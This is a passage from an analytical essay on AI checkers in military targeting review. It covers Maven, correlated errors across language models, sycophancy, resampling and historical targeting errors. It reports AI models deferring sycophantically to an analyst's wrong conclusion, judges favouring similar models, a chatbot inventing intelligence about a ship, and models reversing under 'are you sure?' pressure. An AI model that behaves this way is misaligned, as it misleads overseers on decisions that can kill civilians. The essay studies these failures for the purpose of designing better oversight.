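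Rereading a file can still help. If the old image of Minab did show a playground, a careful model could have found it without any new evidence. A model can also notice that nobody has added anything to a file since 2019. The file's age doesn't establish what the building is now, but it's a good reason to lower confidence and order a new photograph. Rereading can't help when the evidence is out of date and nothing in the file reveals this. Additional readers are then subject to the limit that Dietrich and List proved for juries whose members all have the same evidence.

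Open sources offer a way past this limit, but they work much better in some places than in others. Suppose 70% of the schools and clinics in a city appear in online maps or directories, and 5% of military sites wrongly appear there as civilian. If a search finds no civilian listing, the likelihood ratio in favour of "military" is 95/30, or about 3.2. In a rural district where only 10% of schools and clinics appear online, the ratio is 95/90, or about 1.1. The screen would show "no civilian use found" in both places. The Minab school was easy to find online, so a search feature that would have identified it could still miss a village clinic with no website.

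Online sources also copy from each other. A business directory may take its entries from a map, and the map may take them from an old government list, so three listings can all come from one source. An armed group could create a false listing for a school to protect a headquarters. Both problems are manageable if an online listing prompts a closer look and doesn't settle the question either way.

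AI systems can add invented evidence to a file too. According to Torpey, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded the ship. If a claim like that enters a file as ordinary intelligence, a second AI model could find it and treat it as supporting evidence. The first model would then be the single source everyone else relied on, much like Curveball.

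A person familiar with Palantir's work said the new features had already caught some anomalies. If those were real mistakes, Maven now stops some bad records, but this doesn't show how many it still misses. Catching eight wrong targets out of ten, for example, would make the absence of a flag quite reassuring, but catching eight out of 200 would make it almost meaningless.

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. A rise in deaths doesn't prove that the AI caused them, since a force may also be carrying out more strikes or attacking more crowded places. Lewis told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its operations can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

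### A warning that doesn't change the record

The Yeshiva World reports that Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases on its own. If it flags a building as a probable school, staff may take the building off that day's list, but it stays on record as a military site unless someone also changes the database. A planner who draws up a new list next month, perhaps with different software, will start from the same wrong label, and the check will have to catch the mistake again.

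A warning that stays inside Maven could also have the same problem as the analyst's 2019 remarks, which were correct but recorded in the wrong system. AI makes it easy to produce thousands of such warnings, but somebody still has to investigate each one and update the record. The old database relies on manual entry and there are too few people to do the work, so the backlog could grow faster than staff can clear it.

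If Maven could correct the database itself, any mistake by the model would become part of the record on which every later review relied. If it wrongly changed a clinic's label to "military", the next AI check would draw on that label and repeat the mistake. Human reviewers would see an official entry and a matching AI assessment, with no sign that both came from the model.

A safer arrangement would let the software attach a visible dispute to the official record without changing the label. Anyone who opened the record in any program would see the dispute and the dated evidence for it. The dispute would stay until a named person had examined new evidence, such as a recent photograph, and recorded what it showed. Under this arrangement, someone would have had to examine new evidence about the Minab site in 2019, seven years before the missiles were launched.

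## Why AI checkers repeat the errors of people and of other models

An AI checker can be wrong about the same buildings as the analyst even when it has a recent photograph and has not been given the analyst's answer. AI models learn from text and images that people produced, and different companies train their models on much of the same material. In practice, the checker may also have been given the analyst's conclusion and reasoning, and an officer who dislikes the checker's answer can ask again. These conditions tend to raise the false agreement rate, so the checker endorses more mistakes.

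### Separately written programs that failed together

Some software engineers once hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. They also proposed testing such software cheaply by running two versions on many cases and assuming the output was right whenever they matched. Both ideas work well only if programs written separately fail independently.

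*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers ran every version on a million simulated cases, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at their measured rates.

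About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blame a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. They caution that they tested only one small program and that voting might still be useful.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It tested 48 programs, written in three languages by models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. Many treated the circle that passes through three points as the smallest circle that contains them.

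Taking the majority answer of three programs can't remove a failure that two of them share, but it cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst trio. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419.

### How often language models make the same mistake

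*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. In one collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

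This makes agreement less reassuring on questions with many possible answers. The two independent judges in the earlier ten-option example, each right 70% of the time, were right in 98% of the cases where they agreed. If they choose the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both are wrong, that figure falls to about 93%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher overlap, with models that missed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

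Raw agreement is a poor measure of this problem, since accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure agreement beyond what chance would produce. For yes-or-no answers, the basic formula is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

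Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they agree in 91% of cases, they exceed that by 9 of a possible 18 percentage points, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Two models that are each right 60% of the time have an expected agreement of 52%, so they reach the same similarity by agreeing in only 76% of cases. A score of 0 means two models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would.

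A similarity of 0.5 makes a check much less informative. Suppose one of the 90%-accurate models proposes targets and the other checks them. If their errors were independent, the checker would agree with 10% of the proposer's mistakes. At a similarity of 0.5, it agrees with 55% of them, and the likelihood ratio of its agreement falls from 9 to about 1.7.

The full measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident the models are. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give each option, then adds the products. If one model gives "military" a 51% chance and the other gives it 49%, CAPA treats them as almost as similar as two models that both give it 51%.

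Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. A large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. So a force that picks a checker from a different company may still get this bias. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. The study doesn't establish why, and its similarity scores come only from multiple-choice tests.

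### Newer models, and people

Newer models show the same tendency. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in pairs from a general dataset and a safety dataset. The last three columns of the table cover a case where one of these models checks another, and are calculated from the averages the researchers measured.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Error correlation | False agreement if errors were independent | False agreement at the measured correlation | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
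| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 92% | 0.56 | 8% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Safety | 71% | 0.60 | 29% | 72% | 1.2 |

If the models' errors had been independent, the ratio on the general dataset would have been 11.5. Someone who assumed independence would think two agreeing models were right more than 99% of the time, but they are right about 95% of the time.

Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as leading models from one company. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small models whose weights anyone can download, with an average correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. Agreement from such a checker would have a ratio of about 1.5, so its independence only roughly makes up for its inaccuracy.

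Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole panel fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them got the same 17 wrong. That is 5.2% of the problems, compared with about 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a mistake shared by every model. Still, no method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those problems right.

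Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that estimates of excess agreement can almost vanish if researchers choose a different baseline. For instance, models will miss the same questions if those questions are hard, even if the models are not especially alike. The cause of shared errors matters to anyone trying to explain them, but much less to a commander. As Knight and Leveson put it, in operation "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". A building that is hard for everyone to classify will produce false agreement even if the models are not especially alike. Moreover, when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between leading models barely changed on the general dataset.

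People share errors with models too, though apparently fewer than models share with each other. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of them and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. When the people were wrong, the model was also wrong about 59% of the time, compared with 35% if their errors had been independent. On yes-or-no questions, those rates would mean that the model agreed with people only about 1.4 times as often when they were right as when they were wrong. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two AI models.

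Even this partial independence shrank when people saw the model's suggestions. Of the questions the model got wrong, people answered 36.7% correctly without its suggestions and 20.6% with them. The researchers don't claim that the comparison proves cause and effect, but it fits the earlier evidence that people copy an answer they have already seen.

Training may explain part of the overlap in errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a model trained largely on medical text written by people may absorb the same rules of thumb that mislead doctors. A model trained on analysts' past reports could likewise learn that guards and a high wall mean a headquarters. Prompting a model for contrarian reasoning may not help much. In the forecasting experiments of *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), human and AI errors stayed positively correlated in nearly every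 case, even with such prompts.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to support what a user believes or wants, even when the evidence supports something else. Researchers can measure it by giving a model the same case with and without the user's opinion. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites early tests by Perez and colleagues, who found in 2023 that larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often.

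The problem persists in recent models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. *FIGS* (2026) tested newer models in longer conversations. By its published counts, GPT-6 Astra failed on 27% of the test items, Claude Fable 5.1 on 49%, GPT-5.6 Sol on 54% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 64%, although most failures were of the mildest grade. Results depend heavily on how such tests are worded, so none of these figures predicts how often a checker would give in to an analyst.

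Medicine is a closer parallel, because a professional's opinion accompanies a file of evidence. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave models all the evidence about a patient, then a wrong diagnosis attributed to either a clinician or a lay person. On one set of skin cases, the models' final accuracy averaged 34% when the wrong diagnosis was attributed to a clinician and 61% when it was attributed to a lay person. The clinician label swayed models built for medicine more than general ones. When GPT-5-mini switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, the new answer matched the clinician's suggestion 88% of the time, so the model was mostly adopting the suggestion rather than making unrelated errors.

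An analyst could have this effect without arguing with the model. A line in the file reading "assessed as a headquarters" might be enough. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five kinds of pressure on models that interpret images, and found that the kind called "statement" swayed them most and "conviction" swayed them least.

In the earlier example, the checker can't see the analyst's answer, and it agrees with 80% of correct judgements and 20% of wrong ones, a ratio of 4. If it sees the answer and goes along with the analyst in half the cases where it would have objected, it agrees with 90% of correct judgements and 60% of wrong ones. The ratio drops to 1.5, so its agreement should raise confidence from 70% to 78% instead of 90%. An officer who judged the checker by how often it accepted sound targets would think it had improved, because that rate rose from 80% to 90%.

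Deferring to an analyst sometimes makes sense. If the analyst is right 90% of the time, they would still have about a 69% chance of being right when this checker's own assessment disagreed. A model told about the analyst's record and asked for the most probable answer should therefore agree every time. Its answers would be as accurate as possible, but its agreement would carry no information, so the commander would be counting the analyst's judgement twice.

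Instructing a model to resist the user reduces sycophancy but can cause other errors. In *FIGS*, a prompt that stressed facts cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64% to 7%, but raised its failures from 5.5% to 41.8% on a companion test of whether models still validate people when this is warranted. A checker with such an instruction might agree with fewer mistakes but also reject more sound judgements, so its developer would have to measure both rates again.

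### Reading the argument along with the answer

Giving the checker the analyst's full reasoning makes flawed steps easier to find, but the checker may then accept a false premise at the start and confirm only that the rest follows. For example, an analyst might write that an intercepted call came from a certain building, that the caller was a militia commander, and that the building is therefore a headquarters. If the call came from next door, the later steps can still be logical, so the checker may approve a conclusion about the wrong building.

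*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested models as judges of factual answers, first with the answer alone and then with the reasoning behind it as well. In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and got only 23% right. The rates below are calculated from the published results.

| Judge | False agreement, answer only | False agreement, with reasoning | Ratio, answer only | Ratio, with reasoning |
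| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 3.2 | 7.4 |

Showing the judges the reasoning made the weakest judge's agreement almost worthless and more than doubled the ratio for the strongest. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter, and its acceptance rate for correct answers fell from 91% to 56%. These results are a good reason not to hide reasoning from every checker by default.

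The results also depend on which model wrote the reasoning. When the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote it, all the judges accepted more wrong answers after reading it. Tu and colleagues suspect that its reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when the answer was wrong. In another experiment, they inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, and nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. So the judges were responding partly to how smoothly the argument read. An AI checker might agree with a polished target file, perhaps one written by another language model, for the same reason.

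The judges in this study had to answer without working through the problem first, and newer models may do better. But a judge that writes out its reasoning can still make a similar mistake. In *C2-Faith* (2026), when the model o4-mini missed an error that researchers had planted in a chain of reasoning, it tended to write that the step "directly follows" without checking it.

### Asking until the checker agrees

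Language models often give different answers to the same question, so an officer can ask again if the checker rejects a target. Suppose a checker agrees with 80% of correct judgements and 10% of wrong ones, making it eight times as likely to agree with a correct judgement as with a wrong one. Suppose also that the officer asks up to five times and stops at the first agreement.

If the answers are independent, the chance that the checker rejects a wrong judgement all five times is 0.9 to the power 5, or 59%, so the false agreement rate is 41%. The true agreement rate rises to almost 100%, so the ratio of true to false agreement rates falls from 8 to about 2.4. A commander who starts at 70% confidence and sees only the final "agrees" should move to about 85%, compared with 95% if the checker had agreed on a single attempt.

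Needing five attempts is strong evidence that the judgement is wrong, because the checker would probably have agreed with a correct one earlier. If the commander knew that the checker had objected four times before agreeing, the right level of confidence in the judgement would be about 4%. If the brief reports only the last answer, the commander sees mild evidence for the judgement instead of strong evidence against it.

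Software researchers have seen a related effect when a model keeps writing new solutions until one passes an automatic check. According to *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), the model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks that remain, a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong. Human experts who rechecked mathematical answers for *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also found more false passes among problems that had needed more attempts.

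Assuming independent answers overstates the risk of false agreement when someone repeats exactly the same question, because a checker that is firmly right or wrong will mostly stay that way. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from one model. In the beta-binomial model described earlier, a correlation of 0.6 gives a false agreement rate of about 18% after five attempts and a ratio of about 5.

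But people who want a different answer usually rephrase the question, add a supporting detail or show that they are unhappy with the reply, instead of repeating the question word for word. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten models reversed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?" If an officer asked this after every objection, and the checker withdrew 46% of both its sound and unsound objections, the false agreement rate would rise from 10% to 51% and the ratio would fall to about 1.7, a worse result than five independent attempts would give.

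### Whether better models solve the problem

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so it may not matter much that they share the ones they still make. The arithmetic partly supports this argument. Suppose one model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and another checks its answers. In an older pair, each model is wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. In a newer pair, each is wrong only 5% of the time, but the correlation is 0.6.

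| | Older pair | Newer pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes by the proposer | 200 | 50 |
| Mistakes the checker agrees with | 72 | 31 |
| False agreement rate | 36% | 62% |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 90% | 97% |

The newer pair is the better choice because it lets through fewer than half as many mistakes, and the answers it agrees on are more often right. But most of that reliability comes from the proposer. The newer checker flags only 19 of the 50 mistakes, and its agreement raises confidence by only about two points, from 95% to 97%.

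The reply is stronger when the checker is much more accurate than the person it checks. If an analyst is wrong about 30 buildings in 100 and the model would be wrong about only five, the model can agree with at most five of the analyst's 30 mistakes. Its false agreement rate can't exceed 17%, even if the analyst also made every one of its errors. A very accurate model could therefore be a valuable second reader for an ordinary analyst even if both had learned to make the same kinds of mistakes.

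That limit holds only if the model is wrong about five buildings in 100 in the conditions where the force uses it. The leading models in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were 92% accurate on one dataset but 71% on the other. A model that is accurate when it answers alone may also become much less accurate after it reads the analyst's conclusion or after an officer asks whether it is sure.

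## How to build a checker whose agreement is informative

A checker's agreement should reassure a commander only if the checker would probably have objected to a mistake. A more accurate model helps, and so do choices about the model's inputs, the question it is given and what the commander reads afterwards. Each choice has a drawback, usually delay, extra work for analysts or more objections to sound targets.

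### Keeping the two judgements apart

The analyst should write down a judgement, the evidence for it and a level of confidence before anyone sees the checker's answer. The force can then measure how much the check changed people's judgements and confidence, and the AI can't influence the analyst's first reading of the file. This takes a few minutes per target.

Writing an answer down doesn't make people stick to it, though. Participants in the drone experiments recorded a first answer and still reversed most of their identifications when the robot disagreed at random.

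The checker shouldn't see the analyst's answer either. A folder name or a phrase in an old report can reveal the answer even if staff delete the answer itself. The request can also reveal it if staff only ask about buildings that somebody wants to strike. The FBI had a similar problem with blind verification, so it mixed in cases that hadn't ended in a match. A force could likewise send the checker ordinary buildings from the same district along with the nominated ones.

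A blind checker can't find flaws in an argument it hasn't read. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, the strongest judge became much better at rejecting wrong answers once it saw the reasoning. A developer can get both an independent answer and a critique of the argument by running the check twice. The software stores the blind answer, then gives the model the analyst's argument and asks it to identify the weakest step. The brief should keep the two results separate, because a review of the analyst's argument is not an independent opinion.

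### Evidence the analyst did not use

On May 7, 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade while trying to hit a Yugoslav military procurement office about 300 metres away. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999). An intelligence officer had the office's street address but not its coordinates, and estimated them with a land-navigation technique too imprecise for air strikes. In what Tenet called a "circular process", military reviewers then compared the coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made for the same target.

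The search for protected sites nearby also found nothing, because every database that listed the embassy gave an address it had left in 1996, some four miles away. An AI model with access to the same databases would probably have agreed with the reviewers. Some American officials knew where the embassy was, but nobody involved in the target review consulted them.

As in the earlier example of 100 database sites, one comparison with a recent photograph can catch mistakes that any number of reviews of the same records would miss. But new evidence costs money and takes time to collect, and it must be able to contradict the old evidence. Nuclear warning crews have worked with this requirement for decades.

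### Two kinds of sensor in nuclear warning

The American missile warning system checks a warning from one sensor against others that detect something physically different, a practice called dual phenomenology. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the practice. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars later track the missile itself. Sunlight can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a radar echo.

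Crews needed this cross-check often. Between January 1979 and June 1980, they held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and four threat assessment conferences, which are more serious. They had never held the final kind of conference, which brings in the President.

One of those four followed a false alarm on November 9, 1979. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes how software simulating a Soviet attack got onto the live displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command. The same computer system supplied screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, so all three command posts displayed the same attack. An aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and reported 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. According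 to Robert Gates, later defence secretary, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the President when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

In June 1980, a faulty chip randomly replaced zeros with 2s in NORAD's messages about the number of missiles launched. Bomber crews started their engines. But the displays at different command posts contradicted each other, and data arriving directly from the satellites and radars showed no missiles. Afterward, duty officers at Strategic Air Command had to compare the direct data with NORAD's version under most conditions before alerting the bombers. Officers reviewing a target file could make a similar comparison if they could open the original image behind any AI summary.

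On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and waited for corroborating evidence, which never came. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the detections. Since the same sunlight could produce all five, they deserved little more weight than one.

These cases are good evidence that a separate kind of sensor can expose a false alarm, but weaker evidence that the whole system was safe. The National Security Archive cites Scott Sagan's argument that the same alarms could have turned out worse during a political crisis. Hart and Goldwater also wondered whether crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

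Targeting is harder in one respect, because no instrument can detect that a building is a headquarters. If an analyst relied on intercepted calls, separate evidence might be a recent photograph, a local directory or an account from someone who has been inside. Several photographs taken by one satellite on the same morning would be less independent, because they could all share one error, as Petrov's five missile warnings did.

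### A question that could stop the strike

A checker can answer "Do you concur?" without looking for anything in particular, whereas answering "What shows current civilian use?" requires a search for facts that could make the strike unlawful. The second question also makes the result easier to interpret, because a tester can measure how often the checker finds civilian use where it exists.

The checker should look for any civilian or protected use of the building, and should separately answer how anyone knows it is the right building. A checker looking only for schools and clinics would have missed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Tenet told Congress that nobody assembling the target file would reasonably have asked where the embassy was, and satellite images of the building showed no flags or seals. Asking how the building was identified would have revealed that one officer had estimated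 the target's position from maps. Three CIA meetings reviewed the nomination without examining that method.

A model told to look for civilian use will sometimes find it where none exists. It may mistake a delivery van for an ambulance. The checker should therefore point to the evidence for each finding so that an officer can look at it.

### An answer for missing evidence

The checker also needs to be able to report that it can't judge. Suppose an analyst is right about 70 of 100 buildings, and the checker has useful evidence on half of the correct judgements and half of the wrong ones. Where it has evidence, it agrees with 90% of the correct judgements and 10% of the wrong ones. Where it has none, it reports "no civilian use found".

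On average, the model agrees with 66.5 correct judgements and 16.5 wrong ones, so its agreement justifies about 80% confidence. If it can answer "cannot judge" instead, its agreement justifies about 95% confidence, and the commander knows that confidence for the other buildings should stay at 70%. The commander can now tell which buildings the model has checked, although the model is no better at reading images.

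Letting the checker answer "cannot judge" only works if that answer leads staff to collect more evidence or leave the doubt visible in the brief. Staff under pressure could easily come to treat it as clearance. A developer also has to watch for a model that gives this answer whenever a case is difficult.

For similar reasons, the checker should show when and where each piece of evidence came from. The target file for Belgrade contained no warning about how uncertain the location was, so reviewers elsewhere assumed it was accurate. Conventional software should copy dates from the original records, because a language model might invent them. A recent review date shouldn't hide that the newest image is seven years old.

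The system should log the wording and answer of every query so the commander can tell whether an agreement came only after several objections. Some repeat queries are legitimate, such as one made after a new photograph arrives, so the log should also record whether the evidence changed or only the wording. Otherwise, analysts may avoid asking again when they have good reason to.

### What the commander should see

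Even an informative check can do little good if people respond to it badly. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw recommendations from an AI model that got 15 of them right. Some participants also saw another person's judgement, without reasons.

The researchers measured over-reliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. When the second opinions came from people who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about six. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the fall in over-reliance prevented about three mistakes per 100 reviews, while the rise in under-reliance added between four and five. The overall change in accuracy was not statistically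 significant. A second experiment, with 516 people, found much the same effects whether participants thought the second opinion came from a person or another AI.

A likely reason is that the second opinions carried little information. Even the people who most often agreed with the AI accepted 82% of its correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.4. When they disagreed, the AI was still right about 57% of the time. In the group whose second opinions disagreed most often, the AI was about 74% likely to be right after a disagreement, almost the same as before the second opinion. Yet participants in that group relied on the AI least.

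In this study, agreement did not make people more likely to follow the AI, and second opinions did not significantly change people's confidence in their wrong answers. This is some evidence that agreement does not inflate confidence everywhere. But the study averaged confidence over agreements and disagreements, and participants did not record their own answers first.

In a third experiment, participants saw a second opinion only if they requested one. Among the 31 people who requested at least one from the more agreeable advisers, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for similar people who had no second opinions. Under-reliance did not rise significantly. The result is promising, but the group was small. Most participants never requested a second opinion, and the rest requested them only slightly more often when the AI was wrong. An analyst who has no doubts won't request a check, so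 a force should run one on every target and decide separately how to display the result.

Showing the AI's confidence can help if that confidence is accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles, then answer again after seeing advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled "high" or wrong advice "low", but by only two points when those labels were reversed.

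Participants mostly disregarded correct advice labeled "low" confidence, while wrong advice labeled "high" confidence led many of them to abandon correct answers. The puzzles differed between conditions and always came in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Participants also rated confident advice as more useful, and the accuracy of that confidence affected their ratings much less. A military that chose a checker by asking officers which one they found helpful could end up with the one that sounds most certain.

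The most useful number for judging an AI check is the checker's likelihood ratio, measured on similar cases. The model's own confidence figure, such as "95% confident", is a poor substitute unless someone has tested it. Measuring the ratio requires cases with known answers, which are hard to collect.

Adding written reasons to a checker's output may help less than developers hope. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that a language model's analysis of each decision did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on an AI recommendation. Marking a location is probably more useful than explaining in writing. If the checker marks a possible playground on a dated image, the officer can look at it and form a separate judgement.

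A checker could also adapt its reasons to the reader. In an experiment with 30 people per group, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an assistant that gave counterarguments to people who trusted it a lot and supporting arguments to people who trusted it little. Over-reliance among the trusting was 42% with the adaptation and 56% without it, and under-reliance among the distrustful was 44% with it and 65% without it. A targeting system should copy only the counterarguments, because giving a doubtful commander extra arguments for a strike could remove a doubt that the commander is legally required to take seriously.

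A checker could also show only its objections, so that the commander never sees a reassuring "concurs". *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found that an AI devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the underlying AI performed well or badly. The best display for targeting is probably a specific objection when the checker has one, and otherwise a short summary of what it searched and how often such searches find mistakes.

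### Sincere and assigned dissent

On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemerai Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, including seven children. The Associated Press's *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that Sami Said, the Air Force general who reviewed the strike, recommended putting someone in the strike cell to question the team's conclusions. Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* says he found that nobody involved had raised a concern.

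An AI model could easily be told to argue against every strike, but it would object to sound and unsound targets alike. The fact that it objected would therefore be as uninformative as the agreement of a checker that always agrees, and the commander would have to judge each argument on its merits.

People also seem to respond less well to opposition they know was assigned. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low amount and saw that two others agreed. In some groups, a further member argued for a high amount, using the same arguments whether they were sincere or the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate.

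Sincere dissent led people to produce more original thoughts, consider the opposing position more and change their attitudes more, according to the abstract quoted in *Is "Devil's Advocate" a bad way to improve decision making?*. A devil's advocate led them to think of more support for their original view. In a strike cell, a commander could therefore hear the case against an attack and come away more confident. The reason may be that people can't really argue with somebody who is pretending, according to an interview in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*.

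Assigned dissent can be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups working on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using another formal method of debate, but took longer. The comparison didn't include sincere dissent.

An AI objector may also help junior staff speak up. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), junior members felt less alone when an AI made its own counterarguments. Having the AI anonymously pass on their dissent appeared to backfire, and they became less satisfied with the process. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) warns that too many objections could overload a group and lower the quality of its decisions. These findings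 concern how discussions felt, so they are weak evidence about whether a strike cell would catch more mistakes.

A checker that searches separate evidence and objects only when it finds something is closer to a sincere dissenter than to a devil's advocate, though officers might still treat it as a machine doing its job. Its objection also needs to reach someone who can pause the strike. Before the Belgrade bombing, an intelligence officer who remembered that the procurement office was a block away from the planned target telephoned the task force in Naples. The officer later found support for this but couldn't pass it on before leaving for training. After returning, the officer learned that the strike was planned for that night and called again, but the aircraft was already on its way. Staff in Europe thought the officer meant that the building was still a legitimate target.

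### The cost of more objections

More objections will lead to some wrong reversals, and reviewers may start ignoring them. Suppose a force nominates 1,000 buildings, of which 990 are military. A checker that flags 80% of the 10 mistakes and 10% of the 990 military buildings raises 107 objections, and only eight of them are right. Cancelling every flagged strike would spare 99 military targets, some of which might be used to direct attacks on the officer's own troops, but dismissing every objection would make the check useless.

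The figures from Lu and colleagues suggest the same difficulty. If second opinions changed over-reliance and under-reliance by the same amounts however accurate the AI was, they would have improved decision accuracy only when the AI was right less than about two thirds of the time. Weak objections can therefore do more damage when the analysts are better.

An objection should therefore start a short investigation, not decide the matter. In PRAIM, at least one in eleven of the alerts that radiologists reviewed led to a cancer diagnosis, so people can work with alerts that are usually wrong if each one shows them where to look.

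### When there is no time for separate evidence

Separate evidence can be slow or impossible to get. A cloud may cover the building, or a mobile target may leave before a second sensor is available. Missile warning crews face this problem too. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 American instruction that requires warnings of strategic attack to be as unambiguous as possible. The instruction allows more false reports in exchange for speed when shorter-range missiles are heading towards troops in a war zone.

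That is reasonable because those warnings mainly help troops protect themselves, and taking shelter unnecessarily does far less harm than attacking the wrong building. By the same reasoning, one quick, unconfirmed sign of civilian use could be enough to pause a strike, but an equally quick and unconfirmed agreement from an AI should not be enough to launch it. If new evidence isn't available, the brief should state that the check used only the old file.

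Urgent decisions sometimes leave time for a second check. American forces followed the car in Kabul for about eight hours before the strike. A second team could have used some of that time to look for an innocent explanation of the driver's movements. Said thought that better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike, so a second team might not have prevented it either.

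### Silence from a working checker

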